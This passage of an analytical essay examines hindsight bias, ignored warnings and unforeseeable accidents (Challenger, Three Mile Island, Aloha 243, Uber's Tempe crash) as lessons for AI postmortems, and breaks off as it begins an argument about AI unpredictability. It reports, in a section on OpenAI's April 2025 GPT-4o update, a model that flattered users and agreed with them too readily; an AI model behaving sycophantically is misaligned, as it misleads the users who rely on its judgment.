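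How much self-protection contributes is uncertain. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found an asymmetry in their pooled results, which suggested to them that hindsight bias may come mainly from how people think rather than what they want to believe. The experiments measured what individuals say they believe, whereas a company's statement also goes through lawyers and press officers, who may prefer "unforeseeable" whatever the engineers think. The denial may also be true, so the research gives us a reason to check a claim of surprise against the records but not to reject it.

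### What reduces the bias

The simplest remedy is to ask people to ignore what they know about the outcome, but this mostly fails. Fischhoff's students managed to ignore only a few of the endings. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, a judge warned one of the two groups of jurors that it is hard to estimate how likely an event was once it has happened, but those jurors still rated the flood as more likely than the planners did. A promise to avoid hindsight at the top of a postmortem probably helps little more than these instructions did.

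Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. The 1991 pooled analysis suggested that experts were less prone to it, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Learning may even contribute to the bias. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* recounts a finding by Groß and colleagues that after people learned the true values of some objects, they misremembered their earlier estimates of other objects in the same domain, and also got better at estimating new ones. An investigator who learns a lot about how AI agents fail could likewise find it harder to remember what it was like not to know it.

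To reduce hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs recommend considering how things could have turned out differently, a method they call "consistently effective". In one experiment, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each of several competing diagnoses might be true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. But Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not have smaller effects than other studies. Their result pools good and bad methods, so it does not refute this one, but it makes a modest benefit more believable than a large one.

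The method can also make people more biased. Those who have to come up with ten alternatives find it hard and take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three.

Imagining a different outcome, such as the agent failing at its task and stopping, reduces hindsight bias, but imagining what would have changed the outcome can increase it. The thought "if only she had trained harder, she would have won" supplies a neat cause for what did happen. The lists of things an engineer did not do, which Allspaw and his coauthors object to, may therefore also make a failure look more predictable than it was.

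Hiding the outcome from reviewers should work better than any of this, because they wouldn't have to try to ignore it. Fischhoff's first group made their judgments without knowing the outcome. But everyone at the company will have heard about a well-known failure, so the reviewers would have to come from outside and read about several launches, only some of which went wrong.

Reviewers who are meant to be blind to the outcome would also need documents written before the event. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows why, using tests in which language models diagnose patients. The case descriptions in these tests often come from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Models found the diagnosis much more easily from these descriptions than from a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when the patient arrived. Some of the gap may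 come from extra facts in the later text, so the researchers treat it as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Still, a reviewer who reads a timeline compiled after an accident is not really blind, even if the outcome has been removed.

A language model might suit blind review well, since one can start a fresh copy that has never seen the outcome. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested a similar idea with race and gender instead of outcomes. They asked two models to make decisions on matters such as loans and promotions. Telling the models to disregard the person's race and gender moved their answers further from the ones they gave without that information. The models came much closer to those answers when they could see what a fresh copy had decided without that information.

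For a famous accident, though, even a fresh copy may have learned the outcome in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that models are trained on articles written after an event as well as before it, so a "forecast" of a past event may be recalled rather than predicted. The method is safest for failures that happened after the model's training data ends or that never became public.

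The last remedy is to have people write down their predictions beforehand. This deals with distorted memory, because the investigator can read the old estimate instead of asking for it. It may not change how expected the result seems to people afterwards. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies by recording their questions and plans in advance. Preregistration had no relation to how expected the researchers later said their results were (a correlation of −0.01). Blank and colleagues had expected otherwise, and concluded that researchers had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

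A written prediction therefore mainly benefits other people, who can check it. How much they learn depends on what it contains. A premortem like those Dorton and colleagues recommend might produce a list of forty risks, and after almost any accident one of them will seem to have predicted it. A prediction that also gives a probability and says which precaution the team chose or turned down is much harder to reinterpret. Even if a risk is missing from the list, the team might have been able to think of it.

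### Language models that judge and write

Developers increasingly use language models for this kind of work, so it matters whether the models share the bias. The evidence is mixed and depends on the task. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that in 2024 Almeida and colleagues repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people.

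Several newer models showed the opposite of the human bias when estimating probabilities. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described everyday situations to models and asked how likely a certain result was. In some runs, Jhang also told the model that the result had happened and instructed it to ignore this. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash then gave estimates that were a few points out of 100 lower than those they gave without knowing the result. Jhang could not identify the cause, but the models may have overcorrected. When Jhang dropped the instruction to ignore the result, the estimates rose by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 points for Gemini at its higher setting.

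Nakayashiki's own experiment comes closer to a postmortem. Some AI agents write a short lesson after each task and read it before the next one. Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools, one of which had a clearly better record. In the previous run, an agent had sensibly used the better tool, but the tool had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full record of both tools before choosing a tool for the next run.

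Across eleven models, the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The effect was much weaker where the record stated that failures were independent. Where it did not, a reader could reasonably suspect that the better tool had developed a fault, so not every switch was a mistake. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, clearly let the bad luck affect their choices, while the effect was under ten percentage points for the five from Anthropic and OpenAI.

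Nakayashiki then added three sentences to the writing instructions, telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, much as engineers are meant to do in a blameless postmortem. The share of worse choices fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a different set of instructions, which used the same wording after a success as after a failure and also let the model say that nothing about the task needed to change. We can't tell which of these two differences helped. Google's postmortem rules leave less room for concluding that nothing needs to change, because they call for follow-up actions.

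## When an earlier warning counts as an ignored warning

After a serious failure, somebody usually finds an old message in which someone seems to have predicted it. Hindsight bias makes such messages look clearer than they were, but some were clear at the time. To judge whether a warning was clear, we have to know what else the recipients were reading, how often similar messages came to nothing, and what the recipients would have had to give up to act on it.

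### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, asked why Japan's attack on the US fleet in Hawaii on December 7, 1941 surprised a government that could read top-secret Japanese codes. She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. The signals were easy to pick out once the attack had shown which ones mattered, but before then the same messages fitted several possible Japanese plans. This explanation required neither the criminal negligence that some Americans blamed on officers in the Pacific nor the plot by the president that others suspected.

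On November 27, 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy Department sent its commander in Hawaii what it called a war warning. The message listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii. It can therefore be cited to argue either that the commander ignored a warning or that he was not warned of an attack on Hawaii.

Wohlstetter shows that having a signal is different from understanding it. But since there is always some noise, this argument alone could be used to excuse almost any missed warning. To apply it fairly, an investigator has to count the noise as well as the signals.

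### Danger that becomes normal

Some organizations live with a known problem for years before it kills people, and noise does not explain why. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared public inquiries into three major disasters and found several common causes. People inside the institutions held rigid beliefs about what could go wrong, a more visible problem distracted them from the dangerous one, and they neglected complaints from outsiders.

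Turner, a British sociologist, developed this into a theory in his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, using British inquiries from an 11-year period. He called the time when such problems build up the "incubation period". According to the essay *Disaster Incubation*, Turner chose the term to suggest that disasters come from an interaction between how people think and how they are organized. During incubation, people ignore warning signs, misunderstand them or come to see them as part of normal work, so they let safeguards decay or never build them.

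Turner started from disasters and looked backward, which limits what the theory can establish. Many organizations probably have rigid beliefs and unanswered complaints for decades without a catastrophe, and nobody holds public inquiries into them. Incubation also has no natural starting date, so an investigator who is free to keep looking further back will eventually find a warning.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA handled warning signs before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to O-rings after earlier flights, and each time they worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it, for instance by adding a heat-resistant putty. Because shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable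 risk, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of anomalies the "normalization of deviance".

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the damage alarmed the engineers less than it alarms a reader who knows the outcome. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that the fix had worked. Others were weak, because engineers thought the unusual circumstances were unlikely to recur. Others became routine, and their repetition seemed to show that the machine was behaving as predicted. At each review, engineers compared the latest damage with what they had accepted at the previous review, so the standard could slip a long way between 1977 and 1986 without anyone deciding to lower it.

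This could happen without anyone hiding anything. Vaughan says everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem and its history. But senior administrators depended on the project groups for engineering analysis, so when a group judged the damage safe to fly with, it passed that conclusion up the hierarchy, and the conclusion became the basis for the next assessment. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. NASA's internal safety staff could do little to correct it because they depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An external safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Safety personnel heard about a problem only if engineers had defined it as serious.

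Engineers warned about low temperatures before Challenger's last flight but did not have enough data to persuade the managers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident put much of the blame on individual managers, and thought NASA had taken growing risks "because they got away with it the last time". Vaughan puts more weight on budgets, schedules and the structure of the agency. Foam had come loose for years without destroying a shuttle before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. A few days later, the program's manager still doubted that foam was the cause and said, "We were comfortable with it."

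Engineers looked at the O-ring damage repeatedly in the years before the final launch and reached the wrong conclusion, so "ignored" is a poor description of the warnings from those years. This does not make the accident unforeseeable. Vaughan writes that both shuttle accidents were unforeseen but might have been prevented, and that a long incubation period gives people more chances to intervene.

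### Near misses that look like successes

The shuttle's safe returns reassured NASA, even though each damaged seal showed how an accident might happen. Psychological experiments help explain why. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but gave significantly different ratings after the failure. This is outcome bias again, because the good outcome led participants to overlook how close the project had come to failing.

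In a second set of studies, people chose between a safer and a riskier course. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on how often failures occurred, and gave everyone except the comparison group a final paragraph describing near misses. Those who read that paragraph were more likely to take the risk.

Some reassurance after a safe flight is reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a worn part will fail on one flight in 10 or on one flight in 100. The average risk is 5.5%. After one safe flight, the engineer's estimate should fall only to about 5.3%. After 24 safe flights, the number the shuttle had made before Challenger, it should fall to about 1.8%, assuming every flight carried the same risk. A long safety record is therefore much stronger evidence of safety than a single safe flight. If the part comes back damaged, that is evidence of higher risk, which this calculation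 leaves out.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people who had read about near misses felt less at risk without necessarily thinking a failure was less probable. An organization could therefore record the probability of a failure honestly in its risk documents while its staff stopped worrying about it.

The effect depends on how people describe the near miss to themselves. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces a summary of later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which says that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and made riskier decisions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, reports that people were more likely to take precautions when the account emphasized how close they had come to harm. Postmortem writers who list a near miss as a warning sign should therefore state whether the people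 involved took it as a warning or as reassurance.

### What an alarm is worth

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell) revisits Pearl Harbor and treats a warning as a decision under uncertainty. An analyst who has seen some signals can alert the decision-maker now or wait to learn more. The choice depends on how likely an attack was beforehand and how much the signals change that likelihood.

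A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given month. A certain alarm, perhaps a complaint from a tester, comes before 80% of failures. It also appears in 20% of the months in which nothing happens. Over 1,000 months, we would expect the following:

| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with the alarm | 8 | 198 | 206 |
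| Months without the alarm | 2 | 792 | 794 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The chance of a failure, given the alarm, is 8 in 206, or about 3.9%. That is nearly four times the chance before the alarm, but there are still about 25 false alarms for every true one.

An investigator looking into a failure sees only the left column. The alarm came first in eight cases out of ten, so it looks like an excellent predictor. Nobody investigates the months with the 198 false alarms. The investigator may correctly report that the alarm preceded the failure and still lead readers to think that a failure was likely once the alarm was raised.

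The impression gets stronger if the investigator can choose among many alarms. Suppose the company has ten kinds of alarm, and each appears independently in 20% of quiet months. At least one will appear in 89% of quiet months, so someone who searches the company's messages after a failure will usually find a warning, even if none of the alarms was connected to the failure.

If two alarms, each as reliable as the first, point to the same failure, the risk rises to about 14%. With three, it rises to about 39%. These figures hold only if the alarms are independent. Three employees who raise concerns after reading the same worrying memo provide little more evidence than one.

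A low probability can still justify action. Suppose the failure would cost $100 million, and pausing for the month would prevent it at a cost of $2 million. After an alarm, the expected loss from carrying on is about $3.9 million, so the company should pause. In a month with no alarm, the expected loss is about $250,000, too little to justify pausing. Over the 1,000 months, pausing at every alarm would cost $412 million and prevent $800 million in losses.

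This policy would be right, but it would look foolish most of the time because 198 of the 206 pauses would have prevented nothing. Managers might well abandon it after the first dozen pauses. If pausing prevented only half of the failures, it would cost slightly more than it saved. If a failure cost $20 million, the company would be right to carry on despite the alarm, and a failure that month would not show that the decision was wrong.

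False alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings, but the evidence for this "cry wolf" effect is weaker than the proverb suggests. Dillon describes Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions. An organization that has a false alarm every few months might react differently.

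### Five tests for an ignored warning

The calculation suggests what an investigator should establish before writing that someone ignored a warning:

1. The warning had specific content. It described a kind of failure in enough detail for somebody to choose a precaution. A general remark that something will go wrong is equally common before failures and in quiet months, so it does not change the probability.
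2. It reached somebody who had the authority to act, with enough time to do so.
3. A record made before the event shows what the warning said. Memories of having warned people are subject to hindsight bias, as are memories of not having heard.
4. The investigator knows roughly how often similar warnings came to nothing.
5. The recipient could afford a response, given the probability and size of the loss.

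The fourth test is the hardest to meet, because few people keep a list of warnings that turned out to be wrong. An investigator can estimate how often warnings are wrong by reading the messages from a few months without an accident. If those months contain just as many alarming emails, the one before the accident is weaker evidence than it seemed.

The recipient should have acted on a warning that passes all five tests, but failing to act on it doesn't always mean ignoring it. A manager who never read the message, or who read it and forgot it, ignored the warning. One who considered it carefully and disagreed may also have made a mistake, but did not ignore it.

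### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, had an operator employed by Uber at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator if it could not avoid a crash within its braking limit. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash.

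Five days before the fatal crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, sent an 890-word email to the head of the self-driving unit, its vice president of software, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, published it that December. Miller wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator behaved poorly or the technology was at fault. One was damaged "nearly every other day in February", and Miller wrote that Uber should not be hitting things every 15,000 miles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also said that some operators had not been properly vetted or trained. He proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before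 fatal accident* (2018).

The Drive ran the headline *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*. Miller's email, sent five days before the crash, does well on most of the tests for an ignored warning. He did not predict that a car would hit a pedestrian, but he described inattentive or badly trained operators as a cause of collisions and named a precaution that addressed it. He wrote to people who could have stopped the road testing. Five days was probably too short to train more operators, but Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, so a pause required very little notice. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, writes that The Information checked the email's claims with current and former employees.

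Uber also had the means to act. It had used two people per car until the fall of 2017, when it gave operators a simpler tablet and combined the two jobs, partly to run more cars. In Tempe it had 254 operators for 40 cars. Returning to two people per car would mainly have reduced test miles. A pause would have delayed Uber's research without stranding any customers, since it had stopped carrying passengers in these cars in November.

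The rate of false alarms is less clear because we don't know how many emails like Miller's the executives received in other months, and the frequent damage in February had not killed anyone. But unlike a tester's hunch, Miller's warning reported how often cars were already hitting things, and the executives could have checked that figure against their own records within a day. Minor collisions may have been so frequent that they seemed normal, much as erosion did at NASA, but we can't tell from the email alone whether the executives saw them that way.

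It is uncertain whether the company ignored Miller's warning. According to road.cc, a cycling news site, he was told that the company would review the situation, and some of his points went into a review it compiled after the crash. Five days without a decision is slow for a warning of this kind, but the delay does not prove that nobody took the warning seriously.

Older evidence makes a stronger case against Uber than the email does. Less than a week after the crash, Fortune (2018) relayed a report that Uber had switched to a single operator despite some employees' safety concerns. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found from its in-car videos that 18 operators had broken its ban on using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Supervisors still seldom looked at the videos unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed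 those of the operator in the crash. Uber had months to respond to this evidence and could have used the videos to find out how common phone use was.

The danger was also well known outside Uber. Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and industrial operators had shown that people are bad at watching an automated system that rarely fails, and get worse as it becomes more reliable. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. She may have learned from these uneventful trips that she could look away, just as near misses reassured people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

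Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators occasionally saw people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to handle this, but its software could not predict these crossings. The NTSB wrote that they "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city. It concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight had contributed. The NTSB does not assign blame, but its findings support a judgment that Uber could have foreseen this kind of crash well before Miller wrote his email.

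A second operator might not have saved the woman's life. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

### The GPT-4o update

The warning before OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, was much vaguer. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In its postmortem the following month, the company disclosed that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behavior felt "slightly off". But its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. OpenAI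 launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' comments reached the people who decided on the launch in time for them to act. OpenAI could also have delayed the launch without losing much, since the previous version of GPT-4o was already working. But the comments fail the test of specific content, because "slightly off" could describe a change in tone, a loss of accuracy or an irritating habit, and it does not point to any particular precaution. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but the testers had not explicitly flagged it, and no launch evaluation measured it.

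OpenAI also has not published how often its testers felt something was off about an update that later caused no trouble. If they said so about one update in five, their comments would be about as informative as the alarm in the example. If they rarely said so, the comments should have counted heavily, perhaps more than the favorable results from users, who may enjoy flattery and so rate a sycophantic model highly.

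By OpenAI's account, the company did not ignore this warning but gave more weight to the numbers than to the testers' impressions. That choice looks worse now than it did then. Although a vague warning is a weak reason to cancel a launch, it is a rather good reason to ask for details. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days, asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, and looked for a pattern.

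## Whether some AI accidents could not have been foreseen

In the failures described so far, somebody had noticed something beforehand, even if only that a model felt "slightly off". Two sociologists, Charles Perrow and John Downer, argue that some accidents come with no warning that anyone could have recognized. Their theories are the strongest argument for calling an accident unforeseeable.

### Normal accidents

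In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, which damaged its core. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) called this a "normal accident". By "normal", Perrow meant that such an accident was bound to happen at some plant eventually, however good the plant, not that it was common. He expanded the idea into a theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

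The theory starts from small faults. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and an operator testified that staff would expect to find one or two in the wrong position at times. Nobody could eliminate all such faults, but they rarely mattered because the plant had backups.

But faults can combine. Perrow calls a system interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that are unfamiliar, unplanned or hard to see. An assembly line is not complex in this sense, because everyone can see that a stoppage at one station will hold up the next. In a reactor, a fault in one pipe may show up as a puzzling reading elsewhere. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so engineers cannot test every combination.

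Complexity alone need not lead to disaster. A university is complex, but if its sociology department fails, the physics department will probably carry on, because universities are not tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. If the system is also complex, operators may face a combination of faults that nobody has thought of and have only minutes to understand it.

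Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains why such accidents are inevitable and unpredictable. Suppose a billion possible coincidences would each wreck a plant, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is about 63%. An engineer would be right to expect an accident but could not predict which coincidence would cause it.

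At Three Mile Island, a leak in a minor water system tripped valves that controlled the flow of cooling water. Workers had left two backup valves closed after a routine test, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, but its indicator showed only that the control room had sent a signal to close it. Pressure was falling in the core but rising in the pressurizer, a vessel that regulates pressure. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. The operators feared overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse.

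A presidential commission considered the operators' actions the major cause. Perrow disagrees, because cutting back the water became an "error" only after people understood what had been happening. He would rather hold the owners and builders of dangerous systems responsible. He says they prefer to call an accident "unique", like an earthquake, because then nobody is liable for it. Otherwise they call it "discrete", the result of one bad part or one careless operator, which they can promise to fix. They avoid admitting to a "calculated risk", because that would mean they had known about the risk.

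According to Perrow, no owner wants to call an accident normal, because that would admit liability and imply that more disasters are coming. A company that used his theory as an excuse would be invoking an argument that it perhaps should not have built the system at all. The theory also treats only the particular accident as unforeseeable. Perrow predicted that accidents of this kind would happen, and expected another sixteen or so serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants over the next five years.

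### Epistemic accidents

On April 28, 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737, at 24,000 feet. The decompression swept a flight attendant out of the plane to her death, but the pilots managed to land. The accident resulted from the failure of one major part, not a confusing chain of small faults, so it would count as preventable under Perrow's theory.

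Downer disagrees and calls the Aloha accident an "epistemic accident", one caused by a technological assumption that proves false despite good reasons to believe it. Boeing had divided the plane's skin into ten-inch panels, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. The company expected a ruptured panel to flap open and let the air out safely. Its engineers tested this by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as expected. They also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage section 150,000 times without producing a major crack, far more than the 89,680 flights the Aloha plane had made.

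But the engineers had tested a new, properly glued section in a dry laboratory. The Aloha plane was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air, and salt water had seeped into gaps in its badly glued joints. Tiny cracks formed around neighboring rivets, then suddenly joined into one crack longer than the 40 inches the design allowed for. Engineers can't reproduce every condition in a test, so they have to judge which ones matter. Downer argues that before an accident, there may be no way to tell a mistaken judgment of this kind from a sound one.

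| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Small faults combine in an unexpected way | A well-founded belief is false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Same accident likely to recur? | No | Yes, until engineers correct the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little about the parts that failed | That their theory was wrong |

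Downer argues that an epistemic accident can be nobody's fault. He points out that we do not penalize scientists when new findings overturn their ideas about cancer. He concedes that companies could easily misuse the idea to escape blame, and he has no simple rule for telling which accidents qualify. But he does not excuse every surprising failure. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he blamed a "simple and preventable" manufacturing or maintenance error for the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024.

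The excuse that nobody could have foreseen an accident should also apply only for a short time. In 1954, two Comet airliners crashed within four months of each other because metal fatigue had cracked their fuselages. Once investigators have explained such an accident, engineers no longer have good reasons to keep believing what they believed before it.

The record of the Aloha accident suggests much more foresight than Downer's account does. According to *Boeing 737-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, airlines had reported corrosion in these glued joints since 1970. Boeing stopped using the design in 1972 and recommended inspections for fatigue cracks from 1974. In 1987, it issued an alert that covered the joint that later failed. The FAA required inspections only of a different pair of joints, although on some planes inspectors had found cracks in the joint opposite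 the one that failed, on the other side of the fuselage. Aloha's staff had come to accept signs of corrosion as normal. A passenger saw a crack while boarding but did not tell the crew.

The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the airline's maintenance program as the probable cause, with failings by the FAA and Boeing as contributing factors. The accident could still have been partly unforeseeable. Engineers had reason to be surprised that the fuselage tore open so suddenly, because their tests had suggested that the straps meant to contain a tear would hold. Cracks in the joints, however, should not have surprised anyone who had read Boeing's bulletins. Known problems with the glue also gave engineers reason to doubt that a properly glued test section represented the planes in service.

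Downer says he uses the Aloha case to illustrate his argument, which does not depend on it. He is right that if well-founded beliefs can be false, some accidents will result from such false beliefs. But we cannot infer from this how common such accidents are, or whether a particular company has had one.

### The memos before Three Mile Island

Perrow's model case is also disputed. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that management failures explain the accident, as they explain many other disasters, and that managers often fail to communicate information. He adds that this explanation takes the blame off front-line operators just as well as Perrow's does.

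Much of the evidence is in Perrow's own article. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. The shift supervisor that day later described the event for the American Nuclear Society's website, and the society's *Correcting History Can Be an Uphill Battle* calls it "virtually identical" to the one that started the Three Mile Island accident.

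An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with similar equipment not to cut back the water too early. His superiors took up the proposal and passed it to the customer service division, where it stalled for months. When someone asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler, he said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting. Separately, an engineer at another utility had described much the same sequence in a report that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977 and Babcock and Wilcox the following April. Two months before the accident, the company replied that it had already considered these matters.

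Perrow replies that the memos only look like clear warnings in retrospect. Utilities sent the commission about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and it had no reasonable system for analyzing them. Some of Babcock and Wilcox's own experts thought the proposed advice was dangerous because operators who kept the water running might overfill the pressurizer. The company sent out the new instructions after the accident, but they proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company changed them to be closer to the old ones. Even with the memo, the operators at Three Mile Island would have had to recognize which kind of accident they were in. Perrow concludes that the "warnings" of a normal accident are "socially constructed".

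This defends the operators well but the company less well. The memo described a specific mistake that operators had already made, it reached people who could act, and sending it out would have taken little effort. The doubts about the advice were a reason to settle the question quickly, but the company left it unresolved for more than a year. The dangerous part of the accident had already happened once, though Perrow is probably right that nobody could have predicted the whole sequence, including the tag over the light. Three Mile Island therefore fits "known to some, but not to those who decided" better than "unforeseeable".

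Perrow considered few accidents normal. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out, he excluded the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger explosion and the Chernobyl disaster, which he attributed to serious managerial failures. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its terms badly and offers little help with policy. Downer accepts that the category is small but thinks it still matters, because it reminds people that they can't prevent every accident. If he is right, the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims that a particular accident belongs in the category.

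### Can the theory be tested?

Researchers associated with Berkeley challenged Perrow's pessimism by studying organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability" organizations put safety first, keep backups, let the people closest to a danger make decisions, and study their near misses. The researchers believe that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", as the political scientist Scott Sagan puts it in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). Dietterich (2018) applied the idea to AI early on in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, arguing that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must work together as a high-reliability organization.

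Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*, his 1993 book on American nuclear weapons. According to Robertson's review, Sagan tested them on events such as the Cuban missile crisis and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. No weapon detonated by accident, but Sagan found so many close calls that he sided with Perrow. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) reply in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that near misses can support either theory, because they could show how lucky the United States was or how well its safeguards worked.

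Leveson and colleagues criticize both sides. Perrow lists nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years and airliners rarely crash. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart but has a long history of deadly accidents. Perrow conceded that he may have judged some industries' complexity and coupling partly by their accident rates, which would make the theory circular. The high-reliability researchers had mostly studied systems that were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so they usually have time to correct a mistake.

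*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) concludes that Normal Accidents theory probably cannot be disproved. A plant that has run safely for decades may still have a normal accident tomorrow, and whether an accident counts as normal can depend on where an analyst draws the boundaries of the "system". Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because, even if it is a truism, people build dangerous systems as if it were false.

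The objection applies to the claim that an accident will happen eventually, but not to the claim that tighter coupling makes accidents more frequent. Researchers could test the second claim by measuring coupling in the designs of many similar plants before looking at their accident records, which is roughly what Leveson and colleagues recommend.

People can prevent accidents they have not predicted, which is a more serious problem for anyone who uses the theory as an excuse. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. Perrow worried that safety devices add complexity, and sometimes they do. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But Dulac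 and colleagues argue that the most effective measures often make a system simpler, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or separating parts that need not be connected.

### The argument that AI models are unpredictable

Perrow and Downer wrote about machines that engineers had designed part by part. AI models learn their behavior from data, and some people therefore argue that failures of AI are unforeseeable by nature. The argument goes roughly like this:

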